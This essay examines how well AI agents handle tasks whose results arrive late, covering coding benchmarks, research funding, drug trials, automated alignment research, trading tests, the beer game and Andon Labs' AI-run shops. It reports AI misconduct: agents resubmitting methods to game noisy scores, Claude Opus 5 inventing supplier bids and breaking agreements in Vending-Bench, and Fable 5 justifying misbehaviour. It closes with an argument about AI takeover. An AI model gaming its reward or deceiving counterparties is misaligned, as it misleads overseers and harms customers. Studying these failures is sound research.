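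At each stage, the agent receives the new requirements and its earlier code, but not its earlier reasoning. It never sees the tests or the future requirements. None of the 15 models passed every test at every stage of even one project. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test up to that point at 14.8 per cent of stages (29 of 196). On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra later reached 16.3 per cent (32 stages), a small gain in a year when the time horizons measured by METR were doubling every few months.

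The low scores are only partly due to poor design, because tests from earlier stages carry forward and an agent that misses one obscure requirement at the start can fail every later stage. When judged only on each new stage's own tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1 per cent and met the main requirements at about two thirds of stages.

Orlanski and colleagues therefore measured the code as well. Their main measure, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity in functions with many branches. Erosion rose in 77 per cent of the agents' runs and in 53 per cent of 473 software projects on GitHub, and it rose about five times as fast in the agents' runs. The average number of highly branched functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7 over a run. The comparison with GitHub is rough, because each stage of a run adds a substantial feature, while a human update may change only a few lines.

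An overseer might try to prevent the decline by rewarding tidy code at each stage, but a result from the benchmark hints that tidier code may not lead to later success. When GPT-5.5 was told to avoid a list of bad habits, its erosion score fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it passed also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent. Even with such instructions, most models' code still got worse from stage to stage. Training might have a different effect from instructions, and the project may have been too short for tidier code to help.

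Erosion would matter less if later agents could work with messy code as easily as with clean code. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) tests this more directly by measuring what later agents achieve on code that earlier agents have changed. It concludes that tests starting from human-written code overstate what agents can sustain on their own. Orlanski and colleagues cite another benchmark that chains agents' work across 98 milestones, in which pass rates fell from 80 to 38 per cent.

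These benchmarks come closer to delayed feedback than METR's tasks do, because an early decision isn't really tested until several stages later. But GPT-5.5 took only about six minutes per stage, so developers could put all the stages into one training episode of under an hour and reward the first design for how well the last stage went. They couldn't do that for a real product whose next big requirement arrives in two years, unless simulated requirements were a good substitute.

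### What made splitting work

Making the parts small mattered least. The Minecraft team had tiny jobs and did much worse than one agent. MAKER needed small parts mainly because voting works only if answers are short enough to match.

A reliable check was not enough either, since the first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem had one and still failed. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write programs and computer-checked proofs that the programs work. Dividing the proofs into smaller goals helped Gemini 3, but Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 did better as single agents, although both setups had the checker.

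Independence seems to matter most. The financial teams improved on single agents by 57 per cent even when nobody checked one agent's work against another's. In the puzzle and the Fermat project, a short, exact description (the positions of the disks or the statement of a theorem) gave each worker what it needed to know about the rest. The novels had no such description, because a summary could leave out a detail that mattered later. Programmers can in principle write one for software by specifying what each component must do, but on SlopCodeBench the requirements that would reveal a bad specification had not arrived yet.

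The reliability of the check then determines how many independent parts a team can safely combine. If one proof in a hundred were wrong and a human reviewer missed a tenth of the wrong ones, a set of 29,500 theorems would still contain about 30 wrong proofs, any of which might undermine the final result. A financial report can still be usable with a few mistakes, so its check doesn't have to be perfect.

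An episodic agent could have proved most of the theorems in the Fermat project for an immediate reward. Choosing which theorems to prove is harder to reward, because a poor choice may look fine until another agent tries to build on it. Wiles and other mathematicians had already made most of those choices, and it had taken them years to learn which ones worked.

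## Research programmes

Research funders are in much the same position as an overseer, because they have to decide whether a line of work deserves more money before anyone knows where it leads. Frequent reviews may discourage scientists from work that looks bad for years before it succeeds, but a funder that rarely reviews them may pay for a lot of work that never succeeds.

### Scientists on long and short funding

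*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, appoints scientists for five years and usually renews them at least once. It chooses people instead of projects, lets them change direction, and gives those it drops about two years of funding to wind down. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, typically pays for a specific project for three to five years, and a scientist with few results by the end has a poor chance of renewal.

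A simple comparison would have shown mainly that HHMI picks good scientists. The economists therefore compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They estimated each person's chance of an HHMI appointment from their earlier record, and gave more weight to prizewinners who looked like probable appointees. They then compared how the two groups' output changed after the appointment:

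$$\text{effect} = (Y^{\text{HHMI}}_{\text{after}} - Y^{\text{HHMI}}_{\text{before}}) - (Y^{\text{prize}}_{\text{after}} - Y^{\text{prize}}_{\text{before}})$$

The subtraction removes any constant difference in ability between the groups, and any trend that affected both.

By this measure, HHMI's scientists published 39 per cent more papers and 96 per cent more papers in the top 1 per cent by citations. They also published 35 per cent more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than their least cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' age.

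The scientists published 39 per cent more papers, so a roughly proportional rise in flops, such as the 35 per cent observed, would be expected anyway. The economists took the flops as a sign that the scientists were making riskier bets, since a funder that merely picked rising stars should have got fewer failures. The number of top papers is better evidence of riskier bets, because it rose much faster than total output.

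HHMI may still have seen promise in its scientists that their publication records did not show. These scientists also got more money, more prestige and detailed comments from reviewers, so the study cannot isolate the effect of patience.

The comparison is probably more informative about overseers than about agents. A scientist on a three-year grant avoids risky projects to keep their laboratory in year four, but a strictly episodic agent has no such reason to avoid them. The agent responds instead to how the overseer treats a bold experiment on the day it starts. An overseer who gives the experiment high approval, and doesn't take the reward back if it fails, follows something like HHMI's policy even if each episode lasts an hour. An overseer who rewards only results that arrive within the hour is far stricter than the NIH.

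### Cancer trials and the time to a result

Companies also tend to avoid research with late results. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, studied this in cancer, where the length of a trial depends heavily on how ill the patients are. A trial of whether a drug prolongs life has to run until enough patients have died to show a difference. Two prostate cancer trials from 2011 had median follow-up times of 12.8 months, for men whose cancer had spread, and 9.1 years, for men whose cancer had not.

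Budish and colleagues suggest that companies might prefer shorter projects because they may be more impatient than society as a whole and because patents favour faster projects. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and a company usually files before it starts testing, so each year of trials uses up a year of protected sales. A drug that takes 5 years to reach the market has 15 protected years left, while one that takes 15 years has 5. If both earn the same amount per year and the company discounts future income at 8 per cent a year, the faster drug is worth about 4.6 times as much on the day of filing.

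The economists grouped cancers by organ and by how far the disease had spread, then compared patients' survival with the number of trials since 1973. Groups whose patients lived longer had fewer trials. This could have other causes, such as dying patients being more willing to try an experimental drug. But the pattern was stronger in privately funded trials than in publicly funded ones, as one would expect if commercial incentives were partly responsible.

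Blood cancers offer a further check, because regulators have long accepted early endpoints for them, such as whether the cancer cells have disappeared from the blood and bone marrow. Research on these cancers was much less skewed towards patients with short survival. All six drugs that American regulators had approved for preventing cancer also relied either on early endpoints or on publicly funded trials. The economists used blood cancers as a guide to what companies would do for other cancers, and estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost 890,000 years of life because of the missing research. That is a large extrapolation, because doctors can follow leukaemia in a blood sample much more directly than they can follow most slow-growing tumours.

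Early endpoints therefore affect which research happens, as well as how quickly people can judge it. An episodic agent is like an extreme version of the impatient company, though its impatience doesn't come from an expiring patent. If its overseer rewarded it only for measured results, it would have no reason to work on early-stage cancer until somebody found an early endpoint. The heart drugs that suppressed extra beats show the risk of relying on a bad endpoint.

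### What agents at OpenAI finish unaided

AI research is a convenient field for studying the same problem in machines, because AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of it their agents do. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents, working without human intervention, completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent over the same months. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

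Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Both kinds of task give feedback quickly, and code is if anything easier to test, so the gap has little to do with delay.

An earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes how the company measured success in the first half of the year. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had done what the researcher asked, and the analysis excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome. This measure can show that an agent repaired a broken experiment, but not whether the experiment was worth running. Successes also included tasks where people helped, and in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, someone had to intervene at least once.

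Little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and chose which ideas to pursue. Staff whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers may also prefer to keep those decisions for themselves. The staff credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent had helped to produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

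### Improving a score in half an hour

Agents do much better at finding research ideas when they can test each one immediately. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) then had agents try to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and giving in to disguised requests for harmful help.

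For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature, and five others spent up to 48 hours inventing and testing training methods. A method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement it had achieved. With $s_b$ for the new score on benchmark $b$, $s_b^0$ for the score before training and 1 as a perfect score, the total over $n$ benchmarks was

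$$S = \left( \prod_{b=1}^{n} \frac{s_b - s_b^0}{1 - s_b^0} \right)^{1/n}$$

A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and did nothing on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.33. So an agent could not do well by exploiting one easy test. Methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities also failed.

The best method for each fault improved the model on another benchmark the agents never saw, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvement also appeared in almost all comparisons in a separate audit, in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour in conversations of up to five turns. When the agents could optimise only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise, so several different early measurements together appear to be a much better guide than one.

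The comparison with people covered seven of the ten faults. It used 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A method that fails on one benchmark scores zero, so even one round of revision might have helped the researchers a lot.

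Picking the best of many methods by noisy test scores also inflates the winner's score. If all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard errors above the true value on average. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge this bias and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

In a fairer test of human direction, agents started from a researcher's idea in 30 new runs and chose their own in 30 others. The two sets of runs did about equally well. For problems of this kind, the agents did not seem to need a person to suggest a promising direction, perhaps because a bad one wasted only half an hour.

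The arrangement was already close to a chain of short episodes. Each new proposal began in a fresh session, and the agent's only information about earlier proposals came from a memory file, a leaderboard and a shared forum. The system posted every result to the forum with its code. In a test on one fault, removing the forum cut the share of possible improvement achieved from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent, though each condition had only one run. Automatic posting would also spare episodic agents some of the note-writing that they have no incentive to do well.

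The agents explored little, however. Those working on the same fault mostly settled on similar methods, and 98 per cent of the proposals for excessive agreement with users relied on the same basic technique. In two further runs, an AI judge rejected proposals that were not novel enough, and the resulting methods scored as well or better on the benchmarks. In the audit, the novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on agreement with users. An overseer can evidently reward exploration directly, but has to decide how much to encourage.

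The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the cheats became the reported method, but resubmitting is a natural strategy for an agent whose reward comes from a noisy early measurement, and it would work even better if nobody was watching.

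All of this depended on people having already picked faults that researchers knew how to measure and built or selected the benchmarks. The scores measured a model's behaviour shortly after training, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. In a later experiment, agents corrected an early version of a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. Their corrected version scored 65 per cent on the audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. However, the agents were trying to raise the audit score itself this time, so it was weaker evidence of a general improvement.

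Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect slower progress on faults that appear only after an agent has worked for days. Five agents working in parallel would need 30 rounds to make 150 attempts. The search would take about seven months if each round lasted a week, and 15 years if each lasted half a year.

### Judging proposals before anyone runs them

When ideas take a long time to test, somebody has to choose among them before testing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well AI models do this for AI safety research. They had a model write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

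When one researcher preferred one of two proposals written for the same question, researchers from the other pair initially agreed only 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after discussion, counting only judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident. The final benchmark uses only the 92 pairs of proposals for which a strongly confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues put human accuracy on these pairs at 77 per cent.

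Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, agreed with the labels 60 per cent of the time. With 92 pairs, guessing has a standard error of about 5 points, so this result is only about two standard errors above chance, and as the highest of 19 scores it is probably partly due to luck. However, Fable 5's agreement rose from 48 to 60 per cent as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. The other 18 models scored as low as 41 per cent, and none did detectably better than guessing.

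A model's score on TASTE measures how often it shares a confident researcher's preference. Nobody carried out the proposals. The researchers also worked quickly, with 90 minutes for 15 proposals and about four more minutes per proposal for discussion. One commenter in the online discussion of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead judges AI proposals against what researchers went on to do, comparing their ideas and references with papers that appeared after a cut-off date. This avoids relying on ten people's opinions, but a whole field can pursue the wrong thing, and *IdeaTaste* acknowledges that a match need not mean a good idea. Experts therefore also judged some of the ideas without knowing where they came from. They rated AI proposals that matched no later paper as less feasible and less likely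 to succeed than human papers that also had no match. In the experts' opinion, then, the unmatched AI proposals were not simply good ideas that the field had missed.

*TasteVal* (2026) tests the choice of experiments, with both the human experts and the task budgets set up to isolate that choice. The 24 experts first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field, then directed the same coding model within the same limits on computing and time. This tests judgement better than six minutes with a proposal, because a bad choice of experiment leads to a worse submission. It still covers only choices whose consequences appear within the time limit.

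### Learning from experiments that have finished

Another way to get early judgements is to train a model on the results of past ideas. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and the results of testing both on the same benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs to predict which idea did better, and let it look up related papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs published after its original training data ended.

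The trained system was right 77 per cent of the time, while leading models without this training did no better than guessing. On a set of language-processing ideas, it scored 64.4 per cent, compared with 48.9 per cent for 25 human experts. On unpublished ideas, some of them written by an AI, it scored 63.6 per cent. The drop from 77 per cent matters for an overseer, who would mostly want forecasts about unpublished ideas.

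A forecaster like this could supply the approval reward in a method such as MONA. If forecasts and true values both follow a normal distribution, an accuracy of 63.6 per cent on random pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41 between them. Choosing the idea with the highest forecast from a long list would give about 41 per cent of the gain from choosing the best one. At 77 per cent accuracy, it would give about 75 per cent. Both shares would probably be lower for ideas that an agent wrote to get high forecasts.

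Chen, Wen and Kirchner propose using such forecasters to decide which slow experiments to run, when to stop one early and which quick measurements predict late results. They also suggest training a model on successive generations of AI systems to predict the faults of the next generation from what people knew about the last. Each new generation would provide a real outcome to learn from, but there have been few so far.

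Citations would provide far more examples, since every old paper has a count. But they take years to accumulate, and early counts can be misleading. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (*Bias against Novelty in Science*, 2017) studied papers from 2001 that drew on combinations of fields nobody had combined before. The most novel papers were more likely than others to end up in the top 1 per cent by citations, but they appeared in less prestigious journals and tended to be recognised late. An agent rewarded for predicted citations over three years would therefore learn to avoid some of the best work. Predicting citations over 15 years would be better, but the newest papers with a known outcome would then be 15 years old, which would make them nearly useless as examples for AI research.

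### Late feedback or weak labels

The models may have scored poorly on TASTE because they lack judgement about research directions, having had so little feedback on it, or because the experts' preferences are too unreliable for even a good judge to match.

Random disagreement among the experts cannot explain very much. Suppose the labels and the other researchers are each right with probability $a$, and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

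$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.77$$

which gives $a \approx 0.87$. A perfect judge would then score 87 per cent on the benchmark, and a model that scores 60 per cent would really be right about 64 per cent of the time. By the same calculation, the original 53 per cent agreement would mean that a single quick rating is right only about 62 per cent of the time. The filtering therefore did a lot of good, and the models still fall well short on the cases where the experts are clearest.

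A more serious possibility is that the experts share the same mistakes. If they all overrate a fashionable technique, they will agree with one another and still be wrong. The 25 experts who scored 48.9 per cent on actual results are a warning, although they were predicting which method would get the higher benchmark score, not deciding which question deserves four months of work.

Some of the models' errors had more ordinary causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points, though they tested only 18 pairs. Better training on immediate feedback might fix both faults.

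The forecasting results suggest that a lack of practice at predicting such results held models back in AI research more than the delay itself. Leading models were guessing here too, although benchmark results take only hours or days, and training on a few thousand finished comparisons greatly improved their forecasts. Such practice is easy to provide where archives hold thousands of comparable results, but they hold very few for questions such as which research programme will matter in ten years.

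Researchers should be able to find out how good the experts' preferences are by carrying out the proposals. The proposals were inspired by projects from a four-month research fellowship, so testing all 50 in the benchmark might take 200 researcher-months, or about 17 years of one person's work. Agents could greatly reduce this labour. Even then, the results would show which proposals worked, but only some of what made them worth doing.

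### Dividing a programme between agent and overseer

OpenAI divides AI research into six phases, which roughly indicate where an episodic agent would need help. The table assumes episodes of a few hours to a day.

| Phase | What an overseer can judge in time | What may show only later |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to work on | Whether the reasons fit the known evidence | Whether the direction was worth the years |
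| Design experiments | Whether a result would answer the question | Whether the answer matters |
| Build code and datasets | Whether they pass tests | Whether later experiments can use them |
| Run experiments | Whether the agent caught faults | Very little |
| Analyse results | Whether the conclusions follow | Whether they hold elsewhere |
| Communicate findings | Whether the report is accurate and clear | Whether it changes what others do |

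The work in the middle rows takes up most of a programme's hours, and an episodic agent could probably do much of it already. The division of work between agent and overseer depends on the field. In AI research, a new training method may take half an hour to test, so an agent can also do some of the choosing, and the overseer's main job is to pick the measurements. In a study of early-stage cancer, the agent could design the trial and analyse each batch of data, but its overseer would have to approve the choice of drug years before the survival results arrive.

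As agents take over the rest of the work, choosing directions will take up a larger share of a programme's time. Suppose that choosing directions takes 10 per cent of the time and agents make everything else ten times faster. The programme then takes 19 per cent as long as before, and choosing directions accounts for more than half of that. The overseer would also face many more choices per year without getting more late results to learn from.

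Decisions about when to stop are particularly hard to reward correctly. A failed experiment may show that a whole approach is hopeless, or only that the experiment should be repeated with a larger sample, and the overseer has to reward the agent's recommendation without knowing which. If the overseer tends to approve of cheerful progress reports, the agent will learn to recommend carrying on. A long-horizon agent would at least have a stake in the programme's eventual success, but it would still have to guess which of several unfinished approaches will work. So far there is little sign that models guess this better than the people supervising them.

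## Investment and business strategy

Fund managers, unlike most researchers, get a precise measure of their results every day. But a single day's profit is mostly luck, so it can take longer to learn whether an investment strategy works than whether a drug does. Businesses also get sales figures daily, but may need years to learn whether a lease or a choice of market was right.

### How long it takes to recognise skill

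Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those yearly excess returns. A strategy that beats cash by 7.5 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points, has a ratio of 0.5. If $\mu$ is the average, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $T$ the number of years observed, the t-statistic (the number of standard errors by which the average exceeds zero) is about

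$$t = \frac{\mu}{\sigma / \sqrt{T}} = \text{Sharpe ratio} \times \sqrt{T}$$

Statisticians usually want a t-statistic of about 2 before they rule out luck.

| Sharpe ratio | Years until t reaches 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 |

These figures are averages, so a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 has only an even chance of passing the test after 16 years. It would need about 31 years for an 80 per cent chance.

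Making more independent bets helps show whether a strategy works, but measuring the same returns more often doesn't. A trader who wins 51 per cent of the time, and gains or loses the same amount on each bet, needs about 10,000 bets to reach a t-statistic of 2. That takes one year at 10,000 trades a year and a thousand years at ten. Splitting a year's return into about 250 daily returns gives more observations, but each day's expected gain is so small compared with that day's noise that the estimate gets no better.

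An episodic agent should be at almost no disadvantage in fast trading, because the result of each trade arrives within the episode. An agent that makes only ten big decisions a year would learn little from its own returns, whatever its horizon.

### Past prices and live tests

A learner can test a strategy on decades of past prices in minutes. But a learner who tests enough strategies will find one that did well only by luck. If someone tests 100 worthless strategies on the same five years of prices, the best will have an average t-statistic of about 2.5 and an apparent Sharpe ratio of 1.1. Past prices also don't reflect the effect of the learner's own trades, which matters when those trades are large.

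Language models have a further problem when tested on past markets, because their training data may describe what happened next. A model asked to invest as if it were 2019 may draw on text about the pandemic that later made video calls popular. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that models could recall exact economic figures from before their training cut-off. Telling the models to ignore later information didn't prevent this, and hiding names and dates was unreliable because the models could often infer them. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) found that most of the reported advantage of published strategies disappeared when they were retested over two decades and more than 100 stocks.

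Tests on prices that the models cannot have seen avoid this problem, but they have been short. In *Alpha Arena* (2025), the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts with borrowed money for about 17 days. Qwen3 Max gained 22 per cent and DeepSeek V3.1 gained 5 per cent. The other four lost between 31 and 63 per cent, with GPT-5 last. Bitcoin's price ended close to where it had started, so holding it would have beaten the four models that lost money.

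Over 17 days, a strategy would need a yearly Sharpe ratio of more than 9 to reach a t-statistic of 2. The winner's gain is therefore very weak evidence of skill, especially since somebody had to come first. The heavy losses are more informative about risk, because a careful trader would not have risked so much of the account in so short a time.

*StockBench* (2025) had models manage a portfolio of 20 large American companies over 82 trading days. The best earned about 2.5 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent from buying and holding the shares. If a model's yearly return typically differs from the buy-and-hold return by 6 points, chance alone would produce a typical gap of 3.4 points over 82 days, so a lead of 2.1 points is weak evidence of skill. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) followed 21 models for 50 days and found that models ranked highly as chatbots did not necessarily trade well. All these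 models date from 2025. Newer ones may trade much better, but it would take just as long to show that.

### The beer distribution game

People can make poor decisions when results arrive late, even with almost no noise. The business scholar John Sterman showed this with an experiment in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989). Four players form a supply chain of retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they fill orders from their stock of beer, then order more from the next player up the chain. Deliveries take about four weeks, or three at the factory. Each week, every case in stock costs $0.50 and every case owed but undelivered costs $1. The players may not talk, and only the retailer sees what customers order.

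Customer demand changes only once in the game, rising from four cases a week to eight after the fourth week. Yet the factory's orders rose to an average peak of 32 cases a week, then collapsed as unwanted beer piled up. Over 36 weeks, the 11 teams that Sterman analysed had average costs of $2,028, compared with a benchmark of $204, the lowest cost that a simple ordering rule could achieve with the same information.

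Sterman fitted a version of that rule to what each player did:

$$O_t = \hat{D}_t + \alpha\left(S^{*} - S_t - \beta P_t\right)$$

The order $O_t$, which can't fall below zero, is expected demand $\hat{D}_t$ plus a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between a target $S^{*}$ and what the player already has. That total includes $S_t$, the stock on hand minus any unfilled orders, and should also include $P_t$, the beer ordered but not yet received. The fraction of $P_t$ that a player counts is $\beta$. It averaged about 0.34, so players ordered as though they were expecting only about a third of the beer on its way to them.

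Suppose a wholesaler is 12 cases of beer short and ignores what is already on order. The wholesaler orders 12 extra cases this week, sees the same shortage next week and orders 12 more. By the time the first delivery arrives, four weeks later, 48 cases are on the way. Afterwards, most players blamed the customers, imagining that their demand had risen and fallen.

If an agent played the game in one-week episodes and its reward were that week's costs, every possible order would earn the same reward, because no order affects costs until weeks later. The agent would therefore have nothing to learn from. An overseer who approved orders using the benchmark rule could fix this without waiting for any delivery, but an overseer who reasoned like the average player would teach the agent to make the same mistake.

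Language models play the beer game better than many people. *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI agents cut a supply chain's costs by up to 67 per cent compared with teams of students. If those students had done as badly as Sterman's players, the agents' costs would still have been more than three times the benchmark. *AIM-Bench* (2025) found that models managing stock showed human-like biases to varying degrees. Business schools have taught the beer game for decades, so some of the models' success may come from having read about it, which would make their results weaker evidence of general skill with delays.

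### A simulated year of vending machines

Andon Labs, which tests AI systems by having them run businesses, built a longer simulation. In the original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a model ran a vending machine by emailing suppliers, setting prices and restocking. Even the best models had runs that went badly wrong, in which they misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got into loops from which they rarely recovered. In the Latent Space podcast episode *Reality*, the founders described a run in which Claude reported its own daily fee as a cybercrime. Failures did not clearly coincide with when the model ran out of room for its history, so lost context was probably not the main cause. A model that wrongly believed an order had arrived was making a mistake about delay, but it could have corrected that mistake the next day by checking its storage.

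Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, starts the model with $500 and charges it $2 a day. Over a simulated year, suppliers may overcharge, switch products or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and unhappy customers may ask for refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The model gets tools for notes and reminders, and its score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

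| Model | Average balance over five runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± 1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± 2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± 1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± 1,338 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 ± 1,346 |

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* repeats an estimate that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000. The estimate assumes a profit of $206 a day for 302 days and is not a real person's score. The best model earns about a quarter of that total. The record has risen by an average of $822 a month, and at that rate it would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000. However, GPT-6 Astra's large lead suggests that progress may be speeding up.

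According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices by haggling or looking for other suppliers. Both depend on quick feedback. A supplier's reply shows whether haggling worked, and the next few days' sales show whether a price is too high. The task lasts a year, but few of its decisions take long to show results.

The instructions tell the model that only its balance after one year counts, so the cut-off removes any penalty for losing customers' later business. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5, competing against other models, invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 also misbehaved and found ways to justify it, and describes the model as a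 step back from Opus 4.8. A longer horizon would give a model some reason to protect its reputation, but not to be honest where nobody would find out. An overseer who read the emails could object to an invented bid on the day the model sent it.

### Shops and cafés

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved from simulation to a real shop with Project Vend, in which a version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15. It also gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. After an employee pointed this out, Claude announced that it would end discounts, but it offered them again within days.

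In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added better tools and a second agent as chief executive. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before it quoted a customer. The AI chief executive helped less, since it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Such procedures suit an episodic agent well, because an overseer can check, before the customer pays, whether the agent followed them.

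A newsroom trial with the same two-agent arrangement ended in financial ruin. Futurism reports that the agents, which started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded the shopkeeper to give away its stock. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that the company's other vending agents handled small tasks well but had trouble with long-term planning and general judgement, and often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. None had made a meaningful profit, even with regular human help. One enthusiastically offered customers credits that amounted to a loan on terrible terms.

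Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that acts as chief executive, other agents that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries, and human employees who do the physical work. In San Francisco, an agent called Luna runs a shop on a three-year lease. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found it empty on a sunny afternoon, five months after the project began. Luna had $60,000 left of its original $100,000, enough for another seven or eight months at that rate, and its sales were far below the cost of running the AI. A clerk said, "It's almost like I'm running the store", though he also called Luna a decent manager.

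Lost context explains some mistakes. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that it had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. A better memory would fix this, but it would not have helped Mona, the agent that runs a café in Stockholm. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches to replace fresh ones that kept spoiling. The staff could see these mistakes as soon as the orders arrived, so late feedback cannot have been the problem.

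The café also shows that early results can be misleading. After two weeks, PYMNTS called it a success in the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Six months later, Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the AI's running costs matched or exceeded the café's sales. A new café with an unusual manager attracts curious visitors, so rewarding Mona for its first two weeks would have mostly rewarded novelty. Cheaper AI would reduce the losses, but a café with ten sales a day would probably fail under a human manager too.

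In these businesses, choosing what to sell, where and to whom most resembles strategy, and a long horizon should help with it. So far it is hard to tell whether it would, because the agents make many mistakes that a sensible person would notice the same day.

### Barak and Edelman's argument

Better agents will eventually stop making mistakes like ordering eggs for a kitchen without a stove, but it is less clear how much long-term strategic skill will be worth. In 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that it is worth less than people assume. They divide goals by whether somebody can judge the work on its own merits. People can judge a bridge design or a piece of software this way, but nobody can assess a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

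According to one response to fears of an AI takeover, AI systems with long-term goals could take control from humans only if they were much more powerful than humans who use AI systems with only short-term goals. The argument uses the example of two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. If the first can keep up with the second, nobody needs to build AI with long-term goals to stay competitive.

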